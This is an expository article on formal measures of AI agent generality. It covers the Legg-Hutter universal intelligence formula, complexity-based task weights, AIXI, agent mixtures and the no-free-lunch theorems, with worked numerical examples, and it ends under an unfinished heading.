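# Measuring the generality of AI agents: universal intelligence, task weightings and the no-free-lunch theorems

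## Generality as a weighted average over tasks

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. Its generality is the range of tasks at which it can succeed. Several researchers have tried to express generality as one number, usually by measuring how well the agent does at each of many tasks and averaging the results. A standard reference point is universal intelligence, a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. How much each task counts matters a great deal. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem of a given kind counts the same, no method does better on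 average than any other.

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A measure of generality has to capture this difference, which a measure of chess strength would miss. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then give each part of the definition an exact meaning.

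### Agents, environments and value

On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far. Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given any possible history. An environment is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on how the agent or environment works internally, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.

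The agent receives a reward because a general test cannot rely on instructions. Trainers cannot tell a dog in words which trick to perform, so they give it treats for the right behaviour and leave it to work out the rest. Similarly, the environment rewards whatever counts as success in it, and the agent has to find out what that is. Specifying the environment therefore also specifies the task being tested.

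Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a guessing game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The observation is how the coins landed. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to always guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better, and a player who keeps count of the results can notice this and switch.

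Which of two agents does better over a long game depends on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn after that. After 100 turns the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 turns they are about 900 and 936. The usual way to weight later rewards is a discount rate, which shrinks a reward by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. At a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten turns away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred turns away counts as about 0.004.

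Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable parameter such as a discount rate in their definition of intelligence. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and they define the value of an agent in an environment, written V, as the total reward it can expect to collect there. This makes a discount unnecessary, but the preference between early and late reward remains, now built into each environment's schedule of rewards.

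### The weighted sum

The coin game as it stands breaks the rule because it can pay $1 a round without end. We can fix this by making the first round pay 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so that no one can win more than 1 in total. We compare three agents on two versions of this game, one with fair coins and one with two-headed coins. One agent always guesses 1, another always guesses 2, and a copier guesses 1 first and then repeats the last result. We give each version a weight, and an agent's score is the weighted sum of its values in the two versions.

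| Agent | Value with fair coins | Value with two-headed coins | Score if the two-headed game has weight 0.05 | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Always guesses 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Copier | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

(The fair game has the remaining weight in each case.) Each of the three agents has the highest score in one of the columns, even though the agents are the same in every column.

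Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, define the general form. A weighted intelligence measure is any function Υ on agents for which there are fixed non-negative numbers w(μ), one for each environment μ, such that for every agent π

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all "well-behaved" environments. In these, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute the probabilities, the probabilities are ratios of whole numbers, and every agent has a value between −1 and 1. Values can be negative because Alexander and colleagues allow punishments as well as rewards. Their prototypical case is the Legg-Hutter measure, in which an environment's weight halves for each extra bit in its shortest description.

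They also prove, under some weak technical conditions, that any such measure equals, up to a constant factor, an agent's performance in one specially built environment. One can picture this environment as a game that secretly draws one of the original environments at the start, with probability proportional to its weight, and then continues as that environment. A score for generality therefore has the same mathematical form as a score at one very peculiar game, so only the weights can make it a measure of *generality*.

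To compute a score, an evaluator must choose the environments, how to score results in each, and the weights. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, uses the same sum for ordinary tests of AI systems and warns that the scoring can unintentionally act as a weighting. If results on one task run from 0 to 1 and results on another from 0 to 10,000, the second task will dominate the total unless the evaluator first puts both on a common scale.

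Generality can also be measured without weights. Hernández-Orallo lists two alternatives, taking an agent's worst result or its best, and notes that using the worst result helps guard against systems that score well on many easy problems but fail the hard ones. This works for a modest list of tasks, but not over all computable environments. Some of those environments give no reward whatever the agent does, and others always give the full reward, so every agent has a worst result of 0 and a best result of 1.

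The weights in a practical test can come from several places. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) mentions how often each kind of case occurs naturally and a deliberate decision to concentrate on the important ones. A plain average over a benchmark also has weights. In the terms of *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it amounts to drawing tasks from the dataset with equal probability, and an agent's measured success can change with the mix of tasks as well as with the agent. Adding fifty chess puzzles to a general benchmark raises the weight of chess, even if that wasn't the intention.

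*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines generality as expected performance under a stated distribution of tasks and a stated budget of computation, memory, data, time and tools. V has no such budget and ignores how much computation an agent uses. The paper argues that no notion of artificial general intelligence is independent of the distribution, so a claim that omits the distribution is undefined rather than false. This follows almost directly from the definition. It also matters less in some comparisons than in others. An agent that does at least as well as its rival in every environment never scores lower overall, whatever the weights. The weights decide the order only when each agent does better than the other in some environment, as with the three coin-guessers.

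### Why the weights cannot all be equal

Legg and Hutter want the set of environments to be as large as possible, but they include only those whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This excludes uncountably many environments. Some of these have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction still allows chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. An endless series of coin tosses will almost certainly follow no program, but a computer can easily calculate that each toss has a one-half probability of heads.

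That still leaves infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. If the weight were above zero, every agent's score would be infinite, because infinitely many environments give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. If it were zero, every score would be zero. Averaging over the first n environments in a list and letting n grow avoids this problem, but the result can depend on the order of the list. For example, half of the whole numbers are even in the usual order, but only a third are if the list has two odd numbers for every even one.

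Unequal weights can have a finite total, but they must shrink towards zero along the infinite list of environments, so a finite number of environments always carries 99% of the weight, or any other share below 100%. A finite set of tasks allows equal weights, but if it contains every possible problem of some kind, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that all methods have the same average performance.

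Some environments must therefore count for more than others. Legg and Hutter decide which ones by starting from the agent's position. Intelligence tests often require the candidate to continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, where the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. For any next number, some polynomial produces it after the same first four terms. All these continuations fit the data equally well, so a learner that answers 10 must be relying on something besides the data.

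Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of the data to another that fits equally well. One such bias is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis consistent with the observations, which leads a learner to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A learner with this bias does well in environments where simple patterns continue and badly where they break off, so its average score depends on how much weight each kind of environment gets. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want a test to reward the correct use of Occam's razor, at least on average.

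### Program length as a measure of simplicity

This requires a number for simplicity, and the one they use is program length. A universal Turing machine is a Turing machine that can run any program, and so can imitate any other computer. The particular universal machine on which an author counts program length is the reference machine, and choosing it is in effect choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U print x:

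K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Shen (2015) explains why in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* by counting programs. Fewer than 2ⁿ programs are shorter than n bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ strings can have a complexity below n. Therefore, fewer than 1% of the strings of any given length can be printed by a program more than seven bits shorter than the string.

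To define the complexity of an environment, Legg and Hutter arrange the computable environments in a numbered list and use the complexity, K, of the environment's number written in binary. A serious drawback is that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

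We can turn program lengths into weights by halving the weight for each extra bit, so that a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ. If every string of bits counts as a program, the weights add up to infinity, because the 2ⁿ strings of each length n contribute 1 in total and there is no maximum length. The total is finite if the programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) describes an easy way to ensure this, which is to finish every program with the command END and use that command nowhere else in it.

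If each n-bit program in a prefix-free set has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) has a short proof of it, restated here with coin tosses. Suppose a fair coin decides each bit of an endless string. The chance that the string begins with a given n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. The string cannot begin with two different programs, because one would then be a prefix of the other, which a prefix-free set rules out. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their chances add up to at most 1. For the programs 0, 10 and 11, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Different environments have different shortest programs, so the weights 2^(−K(μ)) also add up to at most 1, however many environments there are.

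All of this depends on the reference machine, but only within limits. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that the complexity of any string x differs by at most c bits between them. A program written for one machine will run on the other if a translator is added, so the difference is at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines and describe K as nearly independent of the choice. That seems fair for long strings, but less so for weights, because a ten-bit difference in complexity changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Alexander and colleagues call the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

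*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses another proposal, the Turing Ratio, which would measure intelligence by success at a broad range of tasks and games. Its inventors acknowledged that they had not worked out what the tasks should be or how to quantify the importance of each, and Legg and Hutter rank these among the most central problems in constructing any intelligence test. Weighting tasks by program length addresses both problems, because it covers every computable task and fixes a weight for each once someone has picked a machine. But the weighted sum also works with any other non-negative weights, including weights based on the tasks people actually face. This leaves open which weights a measure of generality should use and what could justify them.

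## The Legg-Hutter measure of universal intelligence

### From the informal definition to the formula

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They arrived at this definition by surveying earlier ones, more than 70 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), a short early version of the proposal, they write that the earlier definitions share the idea that intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with its surroundings, shows in how well the agent reaches an objective, and involves learning, because the surroundings may be unpredictable. *On the universal definition of intelligence* ranks Legg and Hutter's definition among the closest that researchers have to a consensus.

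Each phrase of the definition becomes a piece of mathematics. "Ability to achieve goals" becomes V, the total reward an agent can expect. "Environments" becomes E, the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. "Wide range" becomes a sum over the whole of E, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of complexity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

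This is the universal intelligence of the agent π.

Legg and Hutter cap total reward instead of using a discount rate because every discount rate imposes a planning horizon. At a rate of 0.95, the horizon is about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 turns, and an agent gains little by looking further ahead. For any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter note that five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They considered multiplying the i-th reward by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, as people roughly do. The cap is simpler. It also keeps scores finite, since no value exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ can't exceed 1.

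A side effect of the cap is that delay doesn't lower an agent's value. If an environment gives its entire reward the first time the agent presses a certain button, an agent that presses it at once has the same value there as one that takes a million turns to press it.

The weights are meant to reward good guessing, even though a good guess sometimes loses. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by saying yes and forfeits it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but in this game that answer gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, and want a test to reward such answers on average.

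For example, suppose the game has two versions, one with the gun and one without, and a player's value is the share of the $200 won. A player who always says yes wins all 20 notes in the harmless version and 12 in the deadly one. A player who says no only to the thirteenth note wins 19 in both. The first player scores higher if the harmless version has more than seven-eighths of the total weight. It does if the gun adds at least three bits to the shortest program.

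The calculation assumes that a surprise matters less if it takes longer to describe. Dominitz and Manski (2025), two economists, object to this assumption in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They also complain that people disagree enormously about what "simple" means. They add that the case for simplicity in machine learning rests on the computation required and on how well predictions carry over to new data, not on any claim that the world is simple.

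Kolmogorov complexity resolves the complaint about vagueness, at least once someone has fixed a reference machine. The complaint about foundations is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter cite strong theorems about prediction with these weights, and they point out that intelligence tests mark the simple continuation of a sequence as correct. But this practice is evidence about what people call intelligent, and only weak evidence about which environments an agent will meet.

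### Complexity and difficulty

The measure gives less weight to more complex environments, but these are not always more difficult. Legg and Hutter call an environment difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They give the example of an environment that has a rich set of relationships between actions and observations but gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Its shortest program is long, so it is very complex, but its simplest good solution is trivial because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result.

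The measure weights environments by their complexity because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses about the environment, not between plans for doing well in it. A test that rewards using the razor must therefore weight each environment by the length of its description, regardless of how easy it is to get reward there.

Every agent gets some score whatever it does, because some very short programs give full reward unconditionally. Other short programs never give reward, so no agent can earn all the available weight. A score of 0.4 therefore means little unless we know what random play earns on the same reference machine. The unconditional part of the score is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another.

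### The ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter rank a series of agents by the formula to check that it matches intuition. They put an agent that acts at random at the bottom, at least among agents that aren't "actively trying to perform badly". The next agent up is a one-step learner, which keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action for each observation. It takes the action with the best average 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Legg and Hutter say that it beats random play in almost all environments, because almost all have some structure it can use.

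Their next example shows what the one-step learner misses. In the alternating environment there are two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. The reward in turn k is 2⁻ᵏ if the agent's last two actions differed, and 0 if they were the same. The environment gives its first reward before the agent acts, so turn 3 is the first turn that follows two actions. An agent that always alternates therefore earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. An agent that chooses by coin flip changes its action half the time, so its expected total is 1/8. An agent that always repeats one action gets 0.

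The one-step learner keeps one average for up and one for down, but neither action is good or bad by itself in this environment. Its exact value, and even whether it beats chance, depends on details that Legg and Hutter leave open. Suppose both averages start at zero and the learner breaks ties by flipping a coin. The first time it is rewarded for changing action, the new action gets the better average, so the learner mostly repeats that action and gets no reward for doing so. It collects about 0.09 in total, less than the coin-flipper's 0.125. If it instead begins by trying each action once, it collects about 0.13.

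The next agent up has a longer memory. Its table records the average reward that followed each combination of the last two actions, rewards and observations, so it can learn that changing its action earns reward. It has to treat all positive rewards as the same, because every one in this environment is a different size. If the table distinguished exact rewards, no combination would recur while the agent was earning them.

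An agent needs to plan to do well in the slide environment. At the bottom of a playground slide, it can rest, which gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴ in turn k, or climb, which gives none. In the turn after a climb, it slides down regardless of its action and earns 2⁻ᵏ. The agent's first action determines the reward in turn 2, so the totals start there. Always resting earns 1/64 + 1/128 + …, which totals 1/32. Climbing whenever possible earns 1/8 in turn 3, 1/32 in turn 5 and so on, which totals 1/6.

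For an agent that flips a coin, let b be the total it expects from the bottom of the slide, as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the turn of the next reward. Half the time it rests and half the time it climbs, so

b = ½(1/16 + b/2) + ½(1/2 + b/4)

This gives b = 9/20. The first such turn is turn 2, so the coin-flipper expects a quarter of that, 9/80.

| Policy | Alternating environment | Slide environment |
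|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 | 0.03 (rest) or 0.17 (climb) |
| Random action each turn | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Strict alternation | 0.25 | 0.17 (climb first) or 0.10 (rest first) |
| Best possible | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Legg and Hutter say that an agent that maximizes only the next reward will stay at the bottom of the slide. Their next agent chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward over the next two turns. Climbing now brings more than five times as much reward over two turns as resting twice, so this agent climbs. It would fail if the ladder took two turns to climb, and an agent with any fixed amount of foresight would fail if the ladder were long enough.

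If "up" and "climb" in the table are the same button, a routine that alternates, starting with that button, is optimal in both environments even though it neither learns nor plans. Two environments are far too few to distinguish intelligence from a fixed routine that happens to work, which is a reason to sum over all environments.

Legg and Hutter's general argument is that each learner on the ladder should score higher than the one below it because it can exploit all the same regularities and more. This is plausible in the long run, but a bigger table takes longer to fill. In both example environments the available reward halves every turn, so a slow learner loses much of it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They also don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments,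 but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a human.

### Does the simple learner outrank Deep Blue?

Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below the one-step learner. They argue that chess has a small weight because it takes a long program to describe, and that outside chess Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial regularities.

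This argument is informal. To make it exact, someone must first add a rule for how Deep Blue responds outside chess, because an agent in this framework must have a response to every possible history and the real machine could only respond to chess positions. Almost all of the weight lies outside chess, so the added rule determines nearly all of Deep Blue's score.

Suppose Deep Blue presses button A whenever the game isn't chess. In the A game, turn k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ if the last press was A. The B game does the same for B. Deep Blue collects 0.5 in the A game, which is the maximum, and 0 in the B game. The one-step learner, whose averages start at zero and who breaks ties with a coin flip, collects about 0.325 in each. If the games have equal weight, the learner scores higher, with 0.65 to Deep Blue's 0.50. But if the shortest program for the A game is one bit shorter, that game has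 twice the weight, and Deep Blue scores higher, with 1.00 to the learner's 0.975.

A proof would have to deal with every environment at once. The gap between the two scores is

Υ(learner) − Υ(Deep Blue) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · [V(learner, μ) − V(Deep Blue, μ)]

One way to show that this is positive is to find a collection of environments in which the learner's weighted lead adds up to some amount m, and then show that all the environments where Deep Blue leads have a total weight below m. This is enough because Deep Blue's lead in any one environment can't exceed 1. This proof would require complete specifications of both agents, a particular reference machine, and good knowledge of that machine's shortest programs, because those carry the most weight. Legg and Hutter don't attempt it. Their ranking may well hold for most sensible ways of filling in the details, but so far it's an intuition about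 the formula that hasn't been proved.

### AIXI, the maximum by construction

AIXI, an agent Hutter defined before the measure existed, has the highest score. It first assigns each environment a prior probability equal to its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). After each turn, it raises the probability of the environments that fit what happened and lowers the others. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

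The earlier coin game, with fair and two-headed versions and halving stakes, shows this on a small scale. Let the two-headed version have weight 0.2. In the first round, guesses of 1 and 2 both win an expected 0.4 of the stake, so the agent can make either guess. Suppose it guesses 1. If anything but two heads comes up, the coins must be fair, and the agent guesses 1 from then on. If two heads come up, both versions are now equally likely, because fair coins give two heads a quarter of the time and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2, which equals the weight of the two-headed version. A guess of 2 now wins an expected 0.625 of the stake, against 0.25 for a guess of 1, so the agent guesses 2 until something other than two heads comes up.

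This policy scores 0.49. The best of the three simple agents from earlier, which copies the last result, scores 0.45 with the same weights. No agent can beat 0.49, because each guess is the best one given the evidence and guesses don't affect the coins. In most environments, actions affect what happens later, so AIXI has to plan as well as predict.

The reason AIXI has the highest possible Υ is short. Legg and Hutter rewrite the score as

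Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ

Here ξ is the single mixed environment that can replace the whole sum, as in any weighted measure. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward in ξ, so it has the highest Υ by definition. Legg and Hutter also derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top rank is therefore not evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

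As separate evidence that AIXI is a powerful agent, Legg and Hutter cite a theorem that its performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. Such environments include many standard problems in prediction, classification and control. No one can build AIXI, though, because it relies on K, which no program can compute. Even if K were known, the search through possible futures would take far too long.

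AIXI still serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, discusses how AI might develop beyond human level. It places this development on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", and says that the theory of this endpoint gives the discussion some formal grounding.

### Mixtures of agents

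Alexander and colleagues studied how combining several agents by lottery affects the score. They modelled the combination on sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot. A mixture agent in effect draws one member of a group before the first turn and acts as that member for the whole interaction.

A formal agent is a rule that maps histories to action probabilities, so it cannot store the result of the draw. Alexander and colleagues therefore define the mixture so that it infers from its own past actions which member was drawn. Suppose the members are "always up" and "always down", with equal chances. The mixture's first action is up or down with equal probability. If it is up, only "always up" could have chosen it, so the mixture chooses up forever. In the alternating environment this mixture earns 0, while an agent that flips a new coin every turn earns 1/8 on average.

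They prove that a mixture's value in any environment is the weighted average of its members' values. The same then holds for its score under any weighted intelligence measure, so a mixture scores no lower than its worst member and no higher than its best. Combining agents in this way therefore carries no risk that their weaknesses will compound, but it also leaves out anything a team gains when its members consult each other.

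It follows that any score between those of two agents is the score of some mixture of them. An agent that is excellent in one run out of ten and useless in the rest can therefore have the same Υ as one that is slightly competent every time.

Randomising doesn't help an agent achieve the highest possible score. A randomising agent's score is in effect an average of the scores of deterministic agents, at least one of which does as well as the average. Alexander and colleagues prove a related result, that any agent at a strict local maximum or minimum of such a measure is, in a certain formal sense, deterministic.

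The same reasoning raises a problem for ranking the random agent lowest. A random agent is an even mixture of all fixed sequences of actions, so its score is the average of theirs. Unless every sequence has the same score, some score lower than the random agent. Legg and Hutter can keep the random agent at the bottom only by counting all the agents that follow these sequences as "actively trying to perform badly", which is an odd description of an agent that ignores what it observes.

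### Exact scores and infinitesimals

Exact scores are rare because the sum in Υ has infinitely many terms and no program can compute all the weights. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024), Alexander and Pedersen found a way to calculate some. They allow punishments, so rewards range from −1 to 1. Each environment then has a mirror image that turns every reward into an equal punishment and vice versa.

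An agent that ignores rewards when it chooses its actions gains as much in each environment as it loses in the mirror image. If the reference machine is symmetric, meaning that it gives each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, the two contributions cancel and the agent's score is 0. Alexander and Hutter had already proved this result, which Alexander and Pedersen describe as the first explicit calculation of Legg-Hutter intelligence for a computable agent.

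To get scores other than 0, they build a machine that is symmetric except for one pair of programs. The one-bit program 1 produces an environment of their choice, the two-bit program 01 produces its mirror image, and all other programs begin with 001. The chosen environment has weight 1/2, its mirror image has weight 1/4, and the contributions of all other programs cancel. An agent that ignores rewards therefore scores (1/2 − 1/4) · V = V/4, where V is its value in the chosen environment. If that environment gives a reward of α at the start and none afterwards, every such agent scores α/4.

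They then choose an environment they call a Garden of Eden. It gives a reward of 1 at the start, takes it away the first time the agent performs a forbidden action, and does nothing else. One agent performs the forbidden action with probability 1% each turn, another with probability 99%. After 100 turns, the first agent still has its reward with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the second, the probability is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. But V is the limit over infinitely many turns, and both probabilities shrink to 0. Both agents therefore score 0, although the first is clearly better over any finite run.

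Alexander and Pedersen conclude that the real numbers are too coarse for measuring intelligence because they contain no infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The hyperreal numbers do contain them. The modified measure keeps the whole sequence of an agent's scores after 1 turn, 2 turns, 3 turns and so on, instead of only its limit. One agent ranks above another if it is ahead at a majority of turn numbers. A free ultrafilter, chosen in advance, defines which sets of turn numbers count as a majority, and no finite set does. The 1% agent is ahead after every turn, so it ranks higher.

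For this to work, they restrict the environments to those in which an agent's expected running total always stays between −1 and 1. They prove that the hyperreal score then differs from the ordinary one by at most an infinitesimal, so it can break ties but never reverse the order of two agents whose ordinary scores differ.

Alexander and Pedersen concede that the reference machine is contrived. They conjecture that similar paradoxes are hidden in more familiar machines, but can't give an example. The new score also seems impossible to calculate, because mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but can't construct one. Alexander and Pedersen answer that the ordinary score is uncomputable anyway, and that finite simulations would show the 1% agent ahead, as the hyperreal score does.

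A discount would also remove the paradox, as they acknowledge, and its absence seems the better explanation for the paradox. Without a discount, the environment that gives a single reward for pressing a button assigns the same value to a prompt agent and a slow one, even with no punishments or special machine. The special machine makes every other environment cancel out, so the tie in one environment becomes a tie in the overall score. On an ordinary machine, the 1% and 99% agents would very probably differ in some other environment, and a real-valued score could reflect the difference.

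### Objections and the authors' replies

Legg and Hutter answer several objections raised when they presented the measure at conferences. One is that the universe has no rule that caps an agent's total reward at 1. They reply that the universe has no rewards at all, and that reward is an interpretation of what happens, as pain is when someone touches something hot. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitors the environment and issues the rewards, and that the cap would then be a property of that system. The agent can't have full control of the rewards, because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. For simplicity, they leave the goal system inside the environment.

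Another objection is that physics might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known physical law is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may solve some problems faster than ordinary ones, but a Turing machine can compute anything they can, given enough time. If physicists did discover an uncomputable process, it might be possible to rebuild the definition on a broader model of computation. Even if the definition stayed the same, computable approximations would remain accurate in a huge range of situations, so a high-scoring agent would probably still do well. Legg and Hutter also reject the objection that a no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, because their measure does not weight environments uniformly.

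The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could score highly on their measure. They say they don't care, because a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to measure.

A look-up table can score almost as highly as AIXI under the formula. Total reward has a cap, so AIXI collects nearly all of its score within some finite number of turns. Each turn allows only finitely many observations, rewards and actions, so a finite table can list AIXI's action for every history up to that length. An agent that follows a large enough table can score as close to the maximum as we like, although no one could build such a table and no general procedure could fill it in.

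Some would include efficiency in the definition of intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter disagree. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity, and describe finding algorithms that maximise it as a key goal of artificial intelligence.

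## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Legg and Hutter answered the no-free-lunch objection by saying that their weights aren't uniform. Whether that is enough depends on the theorem, because several go by this name and some also hold for unequal weights. The theorems below all deal with much simpler tasks than Legg and Hutter's environments. Some are about search, where the task is to find a good input to an unknown function. Others are about supervised learning, where the task is to label new cases after seeing labelled examples. Whether anything similar holds for agents that act in an environment is a separate question.

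### The search theorem

In these theorems, a search problem is a function that gives each of a finite number of inputs one of a finite number of values. For a baker looking for the best oven temperature, the inputs are temperatures and the values could be ratings of each loaf from 1 to 10. A search algorithm is a rule that uses the inputs and values seen so far to choose the next input to query. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible functions, provided that neither queries an input twice. Performance can be any score that depends only on the values seen, such as the best rating so far.

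A small case has three inputs, A, B and C, and two values, 0 and 1, so there are eight possible functions. We can write each as three digits, so that 011 has value 0 at A and 1 at B and C. The aim is to find a 1 within two queries. A fixed algorithm queries A and then B. An adaptive algorithm queries C, then A if the value at C is 1 or B if it is 0.

| Function | Values the fixed algorithm sees | Values the adaptive algorithm sees |
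|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both columns, each of the four possible sequences of values appears twice. Both algorithms therefore find a 1 for six of the eight functions, and the best value each finds averages 3/4.

The same is true of every algorithm, and the general proof is a matter of counting. Let there be N inputs and V possible values, and choose any sequence of m values. For how many functions does a given algorithm see exactly this sequence? Its first query is always the same, because it has seen nothing yet, so the function must have the first value of the sequence at that input. Once the algorithm has seen this value, its rule fixes the second query, and the function must have the second value there. After m queries,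 the sequence has fixed the function's values at m different inputs. The function can have any value at each of the other N − m, so the answer is

V^(N − m)

This number is 2 in the example and doesn't depend on the algorithm. Every algorithm produces each sequence for the same number of functions, so any score based on the sequence has the same average for every algorithm. Running an algorithm that makes random choices is equivalent to picking a deterministic algorithm at random, so it has this average too.

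Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction, adding one query at a time. This works because, in the set of all functions, the values already seen give no information about the rest. Among the four functions with a 1 at A, for example, two have a 1 at B and two have a 0 there. Hill climbing, which moves to whichever nearby input has the highest value, therefore does no better on average than a method that moves to the lowest. In most of the functions, the values are scattered over the inputs as if by coin tosses, so a high value at one input gives no information about the values at its neighbours.

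The theorem proves that all algorithms have the same average performance, but not that this average is low. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of queries needed to find a good input. If n of the N inputs are good, every algorithm needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) queries, averaged over all functions with n good inputs. That is about 100 queries when 10,000 of a million inputs are good. Finding the single best input among a million takes about 500,000 queries on average.

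### Equal averages and unequal contests

Two algorithms can have the same average score even if one beats the other more often than it loses, because its wins may be small and its losses large. Wolpert and Macready give an example with three inputs, A, B and C, and three possible values, 1, 2 and 3. One algorithm starts at A, then goes to B if it finds a 1 or a 2 and to C if it finds a 3. The other starts at B, then goes to A if it finds a 1 and to C if it finds a 2. We can complete its rule by sending it to C after a 3 as well. An algorithm scores 2 points if its two queries find a 2 and a 3, no points if they find a 1 and a 2, and 1 point otherwise.

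There are 27 functions, and the algorithms tie on 16 of them. The one that starts at A wins on six, each by one point. The one that starts at B wins on five, four by one point and one by two, so the totals are equal. The scoring rule is contrived, and Wolpert and Macready say that very little is known about how common such asymmetries are. Still, the example shows that two algorithms can tie on average even if one never loses badly to the other.

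### Which sets of problems give a tie

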